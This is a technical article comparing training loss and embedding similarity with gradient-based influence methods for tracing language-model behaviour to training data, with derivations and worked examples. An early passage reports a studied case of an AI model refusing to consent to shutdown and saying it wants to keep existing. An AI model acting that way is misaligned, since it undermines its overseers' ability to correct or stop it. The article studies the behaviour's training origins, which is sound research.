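# Training loss and embedding similarity as cheap substitutes for gradient-based data attribution

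## What influence is, and what the cheap signals measure

Training data attribution means working out which training examples made a model behave as it does. Methods usually take one piece of behaviour, score every training example against it, and rank the examples by score. The best-grounded scores come from gradients, the vectors that a training algorithm uses to adjust a model's parameters, but these scores take a great deal of computation for large language models. Practitioners therefore often use one of two signals that need less computation. One is the model's loss on a training example, which measures how badly the model predicts that example. The other is how closely the example resembles the behaviour they want to explain.

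A case from 2025 and 2026 illustrates the problem. With GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after that model's launch. The company's staff traced the habit to a reward signal, meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, that gave higher scores to outputs with creature words. They also searched the fine-tuning data of a later model, GPT-5.5, and found many examples containing the words. This is attribution by word matching, which made sense here because the odd behaviour was itself the use of a word. But a word search doesn't measure how much less often the model would mention goblins without those examples. And when the staff looked into other animals, they found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

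Word matching looks much less promising for a response that Grosse, Bae and colleagues analysed at the AI company Anthropic in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). An AI assistant, asked to consent to being shut down, refuses and says that it would like to continue existing. For a model with 810 million parameters, the training passages that their gradient-based method ranked highest shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the response but had little else to do with it; one was about Anglican bishops in colonial America. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the top passages were a scene in which a ship's computer pleads with its crew to stay and another in which a man struggles to survive in a desert. A search for the response's words would probably have missed the desert scene. Nobody retrained the larger model without that scene,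 so we don't know whether it contributed to the refusal.

### Influence as a question about retraining

The influence of a training example on a query is the change in the model's output or loss on that query if someone removed or reweighted the example and trained the model again. The query is the input, or the input together with its response, whose behaviour needs explaining. The plainest version is the leave-one-out effect:

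$$I(i,j) = L_i(\theta_{-j}) - L_i(\theta)$$

Here $i$ labels the query, $j$ labels the training example, and $L_i$ is the loss on the query. The model's parameters are $\theta$ after training on all the data and $\theta_{-j}$ after training on all the data except example $j$. A positive value means the loss on the query is higher without the example, so the example was helpful. A negative value means the loss is lower without it, so the example was harmful.

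Measuring this directly takes one training run per example, which is out of the question for a corpus of millions of documents. Gradient-based attribution replaces the retraining with calculus. Write $g_j$ for the gradient of the loss on training example $j$: a vector with one entry per parameter, each entry giving the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter grows. Write $g_i$ for the same vector computed on the query. If the training algorithm takes one small step on example $j$ with step size $\eta$, the parameters move by $-\eta g_j$, and the loss on the query changes by roughly $-\eta\, g_i \cdot g_j$. The dot product

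$$g_i \cdot g_j$$

is gradient similarity. When it is positive, a step on the training example also lowers the loss on the query.

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which adds up these dot products over several saved checkpoints of the training run, weighting each by the step size at that checkpoint. TracIn measures how much of the fall in the query's loss came from the steps that used example $j$, which is slightly different from what leave-one-out measures. For example, if a corpus holds two copies of a document, deleting one changes almost nothing, so leave-one-out gives each copy a value near zero even when the pair matters a lot, while TracIn gives credit to both.

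Gradient similarity also leaves out what the rest of the training data would do. Once example $j$ is gone, retraining pulls the parameters to a new balance among all the remaining examples, and they resist movement in some directions far more than in others. The influence function puts this in:

$$g_i^\top H^{-1} g_j$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction around the trained parameters. $H^{-1}$ is its inverse, and $\top$ turns $g_i$ into a row vector. Removing example $j$ from a training set of $N$ examples shifts the parameters by about $\frac{1}{N}H^{-1}g_j$, and multiplying that shift by $g_i$ gives approximately the change in the query's loss. The factor $1/N$ is the same for every example, so it does not affect any ranking.

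A toy example shows why the correction matters. A model has two parameters, the query gradient is (3, 1), and training examples A and B have gradients (3, 0) and (0, 2). Gradient similarity, measured by the dot product, is 9 for A and 2 for B. If the training loss has a curvature of 10 along the first parameter and 1 along the second, the influence function divides by those curvatures. A then scores 0.9 and B scores 2, which reverses the ranking. A scores lower because the other training data strongly constrain the first parameter, so removing A would hardly change it.

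For a model with a billion parameters, $H$ has $10^{18}$ entries, so it is too large to store, let alone invert. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) to reach 52 billion parameters. EK-FAC uses a matrix closely related to the Hessian that never has negative curvature, and it treats the layers as independent, so that each layer has its own block of the matrix. It builds each block from two much smaller matrices, one for how the layer's inputs vary together and one for how the gradients at its outputs vary together. It then refits the curvature along each direction that these two matrices define. For a layer with 2,048 inputs and 2,048 outputs, the exact block would have about 17.6 trillion entries, while EK-FAC stores about 12.6 million numbers, three times the layer's parameter count.

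### The proxies

Training loss is $L_j(\theta)$, the model's loss on training example $j$, either at one checkpoint or summed over training. The intuition for using it is that an example the model already predicts well produces hardly any gradient, so it cannot have changed the model much. But loss gives each example one number regardless of the query, so a ranking by loss puts the same documents at the top for a question about goblins and a question about tax law. At best, it separates examples that could have changed the model from those that could not. The most similar gradient-based quantity is self-influence, the influence of a training example on the model's loss on that same example, which is also one number per example.

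Embedding similarity scores each pair of query and training example by the closeness of two vectors that represent the texts, usually measured by dot product or cosine. In hidden-state similarity, the vectors come from the model under study. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026), for example, uses the final layer's activations, either at the last token or averaged over all tokens. In external embedding similarity, the vectors come from another encoder, such as the text-embedding models used in search systems. An external embedding contains no information about the model under study. It would rank the documents identically for any two models that gave the same response, even if one had never trained on any of them.

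Lexical similarity doesn't require a neural network. The standard score, BM25, comes from search engines and adds up a weight for every word that two texts share, with rare words counting for more. Lexical methods scale to very large corpora. *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tool OLMoTrace uses string matching and BM25 to trace the outputs of a 32-billion-parameter model to a training corpus of several trillion tokens in real time. Newer systems also retrieve data by similarity. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, a language model that comes with attribution to its training data, and a procedure for correcting bad outputs that includes retrieving similar training data.

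None of these similarity scores has any notion of a harmful example. Suppose the query is the statement that the capital of Australia is Canberra, and one training document states that it is Sydney. The two texts share nearly all their words and would probably sit close together in most embedding spaces, so every similarity score would place the document near the top. Training on it makes the correct answer less likely, and an accurate influence estimate would be strongly negative. At the other end of the ranking, a low similarity score only marks a document as unrelated. (The gradient of a layer combines its input with an error signal, and similarity captures only something like the input; the next section works this out.)

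This complicates any comparison between the two families, because the same scores can yield different amounts of agreement depending on how influence is ranked. Schoenegger and Roth rank examples from most helpful to most harmful, assuming that training on similar text is more likely to lower the loss than training on unrelated text. Anders and colleagues rank documents by the absolute size of the estimate, so the Sydney document would come near the top of their influence ranking as well.

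### What the gradient-based scores cost

Computing a gradient takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as computing a loss. A forward pass, which is enough to get a loss or a hidden state, does one large matrix multiplication per weight matrix, and the backward pass that produces the gradient does two more of about the same size. The extra work is substantial over a large corpus, but it is not the main reason people avoid gradients.

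Gradients take far more storage than hidden states. For a model with 1 billion parameters, at 2 bytes per number, a single gradient takes 2 GB, and the gradients of 100,000 documents take 200 TB. A hidden state of 2,048 numbers takes 4 KB, and 100,000 of them take about 0.4 GB, which fits in a laptop's memory. Random projection narrows the gap by multiplying each gradient by a fixed random matrix. The resulting vectors are much shorter, but their dot products stay close to those of the original gradients. Other compression schemes learn or choose the projection. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares gradient-based methods that store up to 18,432 numbers per example with a small text encoder that stores 384.

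| Score | Work per training document | Numbers kept | Storage for 100,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | forward pass, which training runs anyway | 1 | 0.2 MB |
| External embedding (small encoder) | forward pass of a separate, smaller model | 384 | 77 MB |
| Hidden state | forward pass | 2,048 | 0.4 GB |
| Compressed gradient | forward and backward pass | 18,432 | 3.7 GB |
| Full gradient | forward and backward pass | 1 billion | 200 TB |

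Grosse and colleagues found that loading uncompressed gradients from disk is slower than computing them again. Computing gradients for an entire pretraining corpus takes as much compute as pretraining did, and a naive implementation repeats that computation for every query. Their main remedy was to hold compressed gradients of many queries in memory and compare each training gradient with all of them as soon as it was computed. They also tried keeping only the 10,000 training sequences with the greatest word overlap with the query, but warned that such a filter hides cases where a model generalises between texts that share few words. If a study filters this way and then finds that influential documents share many words with the query, that result is partly due to the filter.

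Accounting for curvature adds further computation, but researchers do much of it only once per model, when they fit an approximation that they reuse for every query. In *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025), fitting the EK-FAC approximation to a tiny model of about 1.6 million parameters took 1.2 hours, and the pairwise comparisons afterwards took 3.6 seconds. Scoring can take much longer for larger models. Anders and colleagues needed about an hour on 16 V100 graphics processors to score 100,000 documents against one prompt for OLMo2-1B, which has about a billion parameters, so they limited their study to 100 prompts.

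### How to tell whether a proxy works

Researchers have put the cheap signals to several kinds of test, which do not all measure the same thing.

- Ranking comparisons score the same training examples with a proxy and with a gradient-based method, and count how far the rankings overlap.
- Retraining tests remove the examples that a score selects and train the model again. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, uses 60,000 sentences with high influence estimates as one group for removal and compares it with sentences that BM25 picked and with random sentences of matching length and word frequency. Other tests train on many random subsets and correlate the measured effects with the predicted ones, which gives the linear datamodelling score (LDS).
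- Known-source tests start from a fact and check whether the training examples that state it come out on top. One benchmark in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) has 31,479 such facts and about 1.56 million training examples.
- Data-selection tests use a score to choose training data for a target task, and compare the models that result.
- Behaviour-removal tests take out or alter the highest-scoring examples to see whether an unwanted behaviour goes away.

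Ranking comparisons take the least compute of these but are also the weakest evidence, because they measure agreement with another estimate. The influence function has the better derivation, but that derivation assumes the model has reached a true minimum of its training loss, and language models rarely train that far. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that the Hessian may then have no usable inverse, and that the standard repairs move the estimate away from the leave-one-out effect it is meant to approximate. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge this. They checked EK-FAC against a more local target, which is how the parameters would respond to extra weight on one example under a penalty for moving away from their current values. They left open how well that target captures what happens in training.

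If BM25 and EK-FAC pick the same documents, both may have found the real causes, or both scores may reflect the same shared phrases. If they disagree, the proxy could be right. Retraining can settle the question, but deleting one document and training once is not enough, because the order of the data and the random starting point also change from run to run. Sindlinger and colleagues note that the leave-one-out effect is highly sensitive to this randomness and tends to miss the joint effects of groups of examples. A convincing test removes a sizeable group of documents, repeats the training, and includes a control group of the same size.

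A document can state a fact without being where the model learned it, so known-source tests need to check that the model learned the fact from the supposed source. Sindlinger and colleagues do this by training one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that carry a given fact or grammatical construction. They keep the cases where only the first model gets the right answer, then test whether the influence scores identify the removed sentences.

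## What the mathematics says about loss and similarity

For a single predicted word, the gradient of the loss at a language model's last layer has a simple exact form, and both training loss and embedding similarity can be derived from it. Curvature, long texts, earlier layers and changes over the course of training each complicate this form.

### The gradient at the output layer

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in two stages. Most of its layers turn the text so far into a vector, the hidden state $h$. The output layer then multiplies $h$ by a weight matrix $W$, which has one row per token in the vocabulary, and this gives every token a score:

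$$z = Wh$$

The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_m e^{z_m}$. The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct token $y$:

$$L = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_m e^{z_m}$$

Differentiating with respect to the score $z_k$ gives $p_k$, minus 1 if $k$ is the correct token. Collected into a vector, these derivatives are the residual $r$: the predicted probabilities minus a one-hot vector, which has a 1 at the correct token and 0 elsewhere. The weight $W_{kl}$ affects only the score $z_k$, where it multiplies $h_l$. By the chain rule its derivative is $r_k h_l$, so the whole gradient is

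$$\nabla_W L = r\,h^\top$$

To get gradient similarity for a query $i$ and a training example $j$, multiply the matching entries of their two gradients and add up the products. The sum splits into two factors:

$$\sum_{k,l} r_{i,k}\,h_{i,l}\;r_{j,k}\,h_{j,l} = (r_i \cdot r_j)\,(h_i \cdot h_j)$$

*Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (Ran, Xie and colleagues, 2026) builds an attribution method on this factorisation, and *For-Value* (Deng, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same product for fine-tuning. Both methods get $r$ and $h$ from a forward pass, so they don't require backpropagation through the model.

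The second factor is hidden-state similarity at the final layer. Training loss is related to the length of $r_j$, one of the two residuals in the first factor. Both are zero when the model gives the correct token a probability of 1, and both tend to grow as that probability falls. Neither proxy measures how closely the two residuals agree in direction. When the hidden states point roughly the same way, this agreement determines whether the training example helps or harms.

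If two examples have the same correct token, $r_i \cdot r_j$ can't be negative, because both residuals are negative at that token and positive or zero everywhere else. If the correct tokens differ, the product is usually negative or close to zero, because training on either example pushes down the other's correct token. It can still be positive if the model puts a lot of probability on the same wrong token for both, since training on one then corrects a mistake in the other.

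### Four training examples

Suppose a model chooses among three words, Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne. The query is "The capital of Australia is", and the correct answer is Canberra. The query's hidden state is (1, 0), and the model gives the words probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) in that order, so the residual is (−0.4, 0.3, 0.1). The four training examples all have hidden states of length 1. The first is a near copy of the query, and the second has the same wording but ends in Sydney. The third is a related sentence about the Australian parliament, and the fourth mentions Canberra in an unrelated context.

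| Example | Cosine with query | Correct word | Predictions (A, B, C) | Loss | $r_i \cdot r_j$ | Gradient similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.26 | +0.26 |
| 2 | 1 | B | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 1.20 | −0.44 | −0.44 |
| 3 | 0.5 | A | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 1.20 | 0.45 | +0.225 |
| 4 | 0 | A | 0.183, 0.494, 0.323 | 1.70 | 0.51 | 0 |

A positive value in the last column means a training step on the example lowers the query's loss. For example 2, the residual is (0.6, −0.7, 0.1), and its dot product with the query's residual is −0.24 − 0.21 + 0.01 = −0.44. A training step of size 0.1 on this example lowers the query's probability for Canberra from 0.600 to 0.573. The same step on example 1 raises it to 0.615.

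Ranking by loss puts example 4, which has no effect on the query, first and the most helpful example last. It also gives examples 2 and 3 the same score, though one is harmful and the other helpful. Ranking by cosine correctly puts example 4 last, but it ties the most helpful example with the most harmful one. Cosine does well here if the aim is only to find examples with a large effect of either sign, but loss still does badly.

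Multiplying loss by cosine doesn't fix this. The products are 0.51, 1.20, 0.60 and 0, so the Sydney example ranks first. Anyone using this ranking to find the model's sources for "Canberra" would start with the example that taught it the wrong answer.

Deng and colleagues tested their score with the residual agreement set to 1 for every pair of tokens, which leaves plain hidden-state similarity. One test used several kinds of sentence transformation and checked whether each score ranked training examples of the query's kind above the rest. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the full score did this almost perfectly, with an AUC (the probability that a randomly chosen match outranks a randomly chosen non-match) of 1.000. Hidden-state similarity got 0.546, barely better than chance. On a 13-billion-parameter Llama model the gap was smaller, 1.000 against 0.854. The residuals therefore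 carry a lot of information about which task an example belongs to. The test doesn't measure how well either score predicts the effect of retraining, because it counts any example of the same kind as correct.

### When loss gives the same order as self-influence

Self-influence, the closest gradient-based counterpart of training loss, compares an example with itself, so the two factors become squared lengths:

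$$\|r_j\|^2\,\|h_j\|^2$$

The first part expands to

$$\|r_j\|^2 = (1 - p_y)^2 + \sum_{k \neq y} p_k^2$$

The loss depends only on $p_y$, but the last term also depends on how the model distributed the rest of the probability. It equals $(1-p_y)^2$ if the model put all of it on one wrong token, and is close to zero if it was spread over thousands. For a given loss, the squared residual can therefore vary by a factor of up to two. In the worked example, self-influence is 0.26, 0.86, 0.78 and 1.02 for examples 1 to 4. Examples 2 and 3 have the same loss but different self-influence, because the probability on wrong tokens was more concentrated in example 2.

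If all hidden states have the same length and there are only two possible answers, loss and self-influence rank examples in the same order. Equal length is roughly true of many language models because they rescale the final hidden state. With a large vocabulary and equal lengths, the two measures are only guaranteed to rank a pair of examples the same way if one example's missing probability, $1 - p_y$, is more than about 1.41 times the other's. Well-predicted examples often meet this condition. For example, correct-token probabilities of 0.99 and 0.95 leave 0.01 and 0.05 missing, a ratio of five.

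Among badly predicted examples, a higher loss can come with a smaller squared residual. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.2 and a single wrong token 0.8, the loss is 1.61 and the squared residual is 1.28. If it gives the correct token 0.01 and spreads the rest thinly over the vocabulary, the loss is 4.61 but the squared residual is about 0.98. The squared residual never exceeds 2, even though loss can grow without limit, so a garbled document with a very large loss doesn't have a very large gradient at the output layer.

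Loss also matters less if the gradient-based score is a cosine, because dividing each gradient by its length removes the size of $r_j$ and leaves only its direction. In *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues (2021) found that high-loss training examples dominated the influence rankings across different queries in text classifiers built on the language model BERT. Normalising made the top examples more varied. Whether training loss looks like a decent proxy therefore depends partly on which gradient-based score a study compares it with.

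### Representer points

An earlier method reached a similar product by a different route. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, split a network's scores for a query into contributions from its training examples. The derivation needs an output layer that someone trained to a minimum with a penalty $\lambda\|W\|^2$ on its weights. At that minimum the total gradient is zero:

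$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j r_j h_j^\top + 2\lambda W = 0$$

Solving for $W$ and multiplying by the query's hidden state gives

$$z_i = W h_i = -\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\sum_j r_j\,(h_j \cdot h_i)$$

Each training example adds its own residual, with the sign flipped, to the query's class scores, in proportion to how similar its hidden state is to the query's. For the four examples above, the contributions to the "Canberra" score are 0.4, −0.6, 0.35 and 0, leaving out the common factor. The order is the same as for gradient similarity. The query's own residual isn't needed, because the user picks the class to explain.

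*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, points out that the method depends only on the final layer's representation and requires that layer to be regularised. Another limit is that the method decomposes the scores of one trained model and does not predict what would happen if someone deleted an example and retrained the model.

### Curvature and redundancy

The influence function puts the inverse Hessian between the two gradients. How this changes the product is easiest to work out with the approximation behind EK-FAC, before it refits the curvature. For the output layer, its two matrices are $A$, the average of $hh^\top$, and $S$, the average of $rr^\top$, with small constants added so that both have inverses. The influence function then also splits in two:

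$$(r_i^\top S^{-1} r_j)\,(h_i^\top A^{-1} h_j)$$

The correction keeps both similarities but gives less weight to directions that are common across the training data. Suppose that hidden states have an average squared size of 9 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, and that the coordinates are uncorrelated. The query's hidden state is (3, 1) and a training example's is (3, −2). Their cosine is 0.61, which looks like a fair match. The correction divides each coordinate's product by that coordinate's average squared size, so the similarity becomes 9/9 − 2/1 = −1. It is negative because the vectors agree only on the first coordinate, which is large for nearly everything in the corpus, and disagree on the second, which tells examples apart.

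Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, tested what each part of the formula contributes, using a logistic regression that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. With two classes, each residual is a single number, and the sign of the residual agreement depends only on whether the labels match. Pixel values are never negative, so the dot product of any two images is zero or more. Leaving out the Hessian therefore made every training image of a 7 count as helpful for a test image of a 7, although many were harmful according to the full formula. Leaving out the training example's loss term instead overestimated the influence of many images that the model already classified well. Koh and Liang also checked the full formula by retraining on a version with all ten digits, and its predictions closely matched the measured changes.

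They describe the inverse Hessian as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points to a removal. A one-parameter model illustrates this. Its parameter is its prediction for every example, and it minimises half the squared error on ten examples, nine with the answer 1 and one with the answer 0. The best value is the average, 0.9. Removing one of the nine lowers it to 0.889, a change of −0.011, which the influence function estimates well at −0.010. Removing the single 0 raises it to 1, a change about nine times as large.

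Loss gets this right, at 0.405 for the lone 0 and 0.005 for each of the nine others. Those nine have a low loss because there are nine of them, so loss reflects some of the redundancy that embedding similarity misses. Each copy's similarity score would be the same however many copies there were.

Deleting all nine, however, lowers the prediction from 0.9 to 0, while the nine influence estimates add up to a change of −0.09, which is ten times too small. Removing a group can change the parameters a lot, and a first-order estimate may then be far off. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) addresses this problem with a second-order estimate, which correlated better with the true effects for linear models. When a fact appears in hundreds of documents, each document can have low loss and low individual influence even if the model learned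 the fact entirely from that group.

In practice, the Hessian sometimes makes little difference to the ranking. Pezeshkpour and colleagues found that influence functions and uncorrected gradient similarity ranked training examples almost identically for their BERT classifiers. But they restricted the calculation to the top layers and used a large scaling factor to make their inverse-Hessian approximation converge. That factor may have kept the result close to the uncorrected gradient, so this is weak evidence that curvature is unimportant.

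### From one token to a document

A document has many predicted tokens, and its gradient at the output layer is the sum of $r\,h^\top$ over all of them. Comparing two documents means comparing every token of one with every token of the other:

$$\sum_{t}\sum_{s} (r_{i,t} \cdot r_{j,s})\,(h_{i,t} \cdot h_{j,s})$$

Here $t$ runs over the query's tokens and $s$ over the training document's, so a 50-token query and a 500-token document give 25,000 pairs. Tokens that the model predicts with confidence have residuals near zero and contribute almost nothing to the sum. Many embedding scores average hidden states over a document, which gives those tokens the same weight as tokens that carry new information. Deng and colleagues suggest this is one reason plain similarity did so badly in their tests.

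Average loss has the opposite problem, because it can be low even when the model predicts a few important tokens badly. Take a 100-token document in which the model gives 99 tokens a probability of 0.99 and one token, say a name, a probability of 0.01. The average loss is 0.056, low enough for most loss filters to treat the document as already learned. But the residual at the name is nearly as large as it would be if the model were guessing at random, so training on that token could strongly affect the model's answer to a query about the name.

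The missing factor doesn't need much storage. Ran and colleagues kept each residual only at the model's 128 most likely tokens and the correct one. These entries cover about 0.24% of the vocabulary but retain 99.6% of the residual's squared length. A method that already saves hidden states could save these numbers from the same forward pass.

### Earlier layers

The gradient of every weight matrix below the output layer has the same general form, an error signal times the layer's input. Gradient similarity for the whole model is the sum of the layers' contributions, and each contribution combines agreement between error signals with similarity between inputs. The output layer passes back the error $W^\top r$, which is the average of the tokens' output vectors, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities, minus the correct token's output vector.

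Multiplying by $W^\top$ changes which errors count as similar. At the output layer, "sofa" and "couch" are separate entries of the residual, so errors on them are unrelated. Below that layer, the two errors are similar if the words have similar output vectors. Ran and colleagues illustrate this with a query about a cat sleeping on a blanket and seven candidate sentences. Scoring with $r$ ranked "Cat food, blanket orders" above "Feline dozing on coverlet", and scoring with $W^\top r$ reversed the order. The example is only an illustration, but it shows that a gradient taken from the output layer alone favours sentences that share words with the query, much as BM25 does.

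It is less clear how much the lower layers matter overall. Ran and colleagues found that the output layer's squared gradient was up to 27.8 times that of the average layer below it, in a 32-billion-parameter model. Even at that ratio, about 70% of the total would lie outside the output layer in a model with 64 such lower layers. Zhang, Wong and colleagues (2026), whose method *LESSER* chooses training data with output-layer gradients, report a median rank correlation of 0.52 between output-layer and full-gradient rankings of individual examples. So the factorisation explains a good part of the full-gradient ranking but leaves a lot of it unexplained.

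Researchers also disagree about which layers carry the most useful signal. In *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) argued against using the last layer. They trained a small network to sort news articles into four topics and measured the average cosine between the gradients of two different examples, which rose from 0.035 at the first layer to 0.23 at the last. They attribute this to "shared logic" in the later layers, meaning features that many unrelated texts activate. In their account, different examples produce large, opposing gradients on the same weights, and the resulting updates cancel. Each example then gets a large influence score through weights that hardly changed during training.

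One proposed method uses the gradients of the word embeddings, the vectors at the bottom of the model that represent each word. Only words that occur in both texts contribute to the score, but their contribution depends on context because the error signal passes down through every layer above. In one example, the gradients for "not" were similar between two sentences that used it as a plain negation (0.34), but not between one of those and a sentence with "not only" (−0.05).

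To test the idea, Yeh and colleagues fine-tuned a small BERT model on 50,000 comments labelled as toxic or not. For each query, they deleted the 10 to 100 most helpful examples according to each score and retrained ten times. Deleting the examples chosen by last-layer gradients lowered the probability of the correct class by 0.013 on average, compared with 0.100 for word-embedding gradients. A hybrid score that kept the agreement between errors but replaced hidden-state similarity with word overlap lowered it by 0.067. On a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the hybrid had almost no effect (0.004), while word-embedding gradients still worked.

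Vitel and Chhabra (2025) disputed both the explanation and the recommendation in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*. They added noise to eight language-understanding datasets, fine-tuned four models of up to 7 billion parameters, deleted the 30% of examples with the lowest influence scores and retrained. The amount of cancellation in a layer barely predicted how well this worked, with correlations between −0.3 and 0.3. They also proved that including weights with high cancellation can make noisy examples easier to separate from clean ones. In the larger models, early and middle attention layers usually worked best.

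The final classification layer usually gave the worst results when scores were averaged over validation examples. When the training examples to remove were instead chosen by a vote across validation examples, one method that used only this layer rose from 12th place to joint first on the largest model. For the one-billion-parameter Llama model, no choice of layer beat deleting examples at random.

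Yeh and colleagues looked for examples that affect one prediction, while Vitel and Chhabra looked for examples that harm performance on a whole validation set. Vitel and Chhabra report the same pattern on text-generation data, but most of the evidence in both papers comes from classifiers, as Yeh and colleagues acknowledge about their own. This matters especially for the last layer, because the number of classes limits how much residuals can differ. A residual's entries always sum to zero, so with four classes it has only three independent directions, and many unrelated examples are bound to share them. In next-token prediction, a residual has tens of thousands of independent directions. The case against the last layer may therefore be weaker for language models, but neither paper settles which layer best predicts retraining effects in those models.

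### Changes over the course of training

All of these quantities depend on the checkpoint used to compute them. Suppose a training example and a query both need the same token, and the model gives it a probability of 0.1 in both cases early in training and 0.99 at the end. The correct token's contribution to the residual agreement falls from 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 to 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. A gradient score from the final checkpoint would be thousands of times smaller than an early one, even if the model learned the answer from this example. The inverse Hessian partly offsets this, because confident predictions also reduce the curvature of the loss.

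TracIn's sum over checkpoints also includes the earlier, larger values. Deng and colleagues compute their scores once, before fine-tuning, and note that an example's value may change during training. Hidden states also change, so hidden-state similarity depends on the checkpoint, whereas an external embedding stays fixed.

The choice of checkpoint can reverse a ranking of examples by training loss. At the end of training, the examples with the highest loss are those the model never learned to predict, and an example it learned thoroughly looks unimportant. Summing the loss over training includes the period when that example's residual was still large. The sum is also high for a passage of random characters, which the model predicts badly throughout training.

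## Experiments on training loss as a signal of influence

Training loss ignores the query, so most experiments have used it for tasks that don't involve one, such as finding wrong labels, estimating how far a model memorised an example, and deciding which examples to keep. Most of this work has used image classifiers, which are trained on the same data many times until they fit nearly all of it. Language models are trained on most of their pretraining text only once or a few times, so a high loss can mean something different for them.

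### Finding mislabelled examples

A wrong label conflicts with the pattern in the rest of the data, so a model usually takes longer to fit it. Pruthi and colleagues tested whether self-influence can find such labels. They changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, to the wrong class that a trained model scored highest. They then ranked the images by self-influence, computed at the last layer and summed over checkpoints. The top 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the relabeled images. The top 20% of the rankings by influence functions and by representer points each contained fewer than half of them.

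Last-layer self-influence depends mostly on the size of the residual, so loss summed over the same checkpoints would probably have produced a similar ranking. Loss at the end of training would have worked much less well. The network reached 99.6% accuracy on its altered training set, so it disagreed with the given label on only about 200 images. Since 5,000 labels were wrong, it had fitted at least 96% of them. *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* (2023) reports a similar case, in which networks fitted every corrupted label by the end of training. A score based on how sharply the loss curves around each input, accumulated over training, still ranked the corrupted examples among the highest.

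Embedding similarity does badly at finding mislabelled training examples because it doesn't take the label into account. *Gradient-Based Automated Iterative Recovery for Parameter-Efficient Tuning* (2023) tested this on classifiers for offensive comments, with 30% of the training labels flipped. Each round, the procedure retrieved the three closest training comments for every validation comment the classifier got wrong, then relabelled the 20 retrieved most often. With gradient similarity, 38% to 53% of the relabelled comments had a flipped label, depending on the model and dataset. With embeddings from an external text encoder, 18% to 22% did, about the same as for comments chosen at random.

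A high loss also doesn't distinguish a mislabelled example from a rare but correct one. *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (2022) tried to separate them by measuring how soon a model forgets an example once it trains on other data. In a synthetic test, the model quickly forgot mislabelled examples from common groups but retained correctly labelled examples from rare groups. But when the mislabelled examples also came from rare groups, the model retained them for nearly as long as the correct ones.

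### Estimating memorisation

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured memorisation by retraining. Their score for example $j$ is

$$\text{mem}(j) = P(\text{correct on } j \mid \text{trained with } j) - P(\text{correct on } j \mid \text{trained without } j)$$

Each probability is the share of training runs, with different random seeds, in which the model gets the example right. The score therefore measures self-influence through retraining, using accuracy instead of loss. If a model gets an example right in 100% of runs that include it and in 10% of runs that leave it out, the example's memorisation score is 0.9. But its final loss is close to zero, like that of an easy example that the model would have got right without training on it.

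Estimating the score separately for each example, with a standard deviation of 0.1, takes about 100 runs per example, or 5 million runs for a dataset of 50,000. Feldman and Zhang avoided this by training each model on a random 70% of the data. Each example was then missing from about 30% of the models, so they could use the same models to score every example. They still needed 4,000 models for CIFAR-100, a version of the photograph dataset with 100 classes, and 2,000 for ImageNet, which has over a million photographs.

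About 32% of ImageNet examples had memorisation scores of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for a random set of the same size. The memorised examples were a mix of unusual and mislabelled images, so some were useful and others probably were not.

Feldman and Zhang also looked for memorised training images that strongly affected the model's prediction on a particular test image of the same class. They found 1,641 such pairs in ImageNet, covering 1,462 test images, of which 1,298 were paired with only one training image. These pairs link memorisation to influence on other examples, but only for about 3% of the test set. A memorisation score also doesn't identify which test predictions a training example affects.

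A version of the method that used less compute trained the network once on all the data and then retrained only its last layer on each subset. It failed completely at detecting memorised examples. The lower layers had already been trained on every example, so leaving one out when retraining the last layer did not remove what the lower layers had learned from it.

Loss summed over training is a substitute that takes much less compute. The invented numbers below illustrate why it helps and where it goes wrong. The last column compares the final loss with the loss of a model that never saw the example.

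| Example | Probability of correct answer at four checkpoints | Same, from a model that never saw it | Final loss | Average loss | Unseen loss minus final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 0.80, 0.95, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Rare | 0.10, 0.30, 0.80, 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.93 | 2.29 |
| Random | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 |

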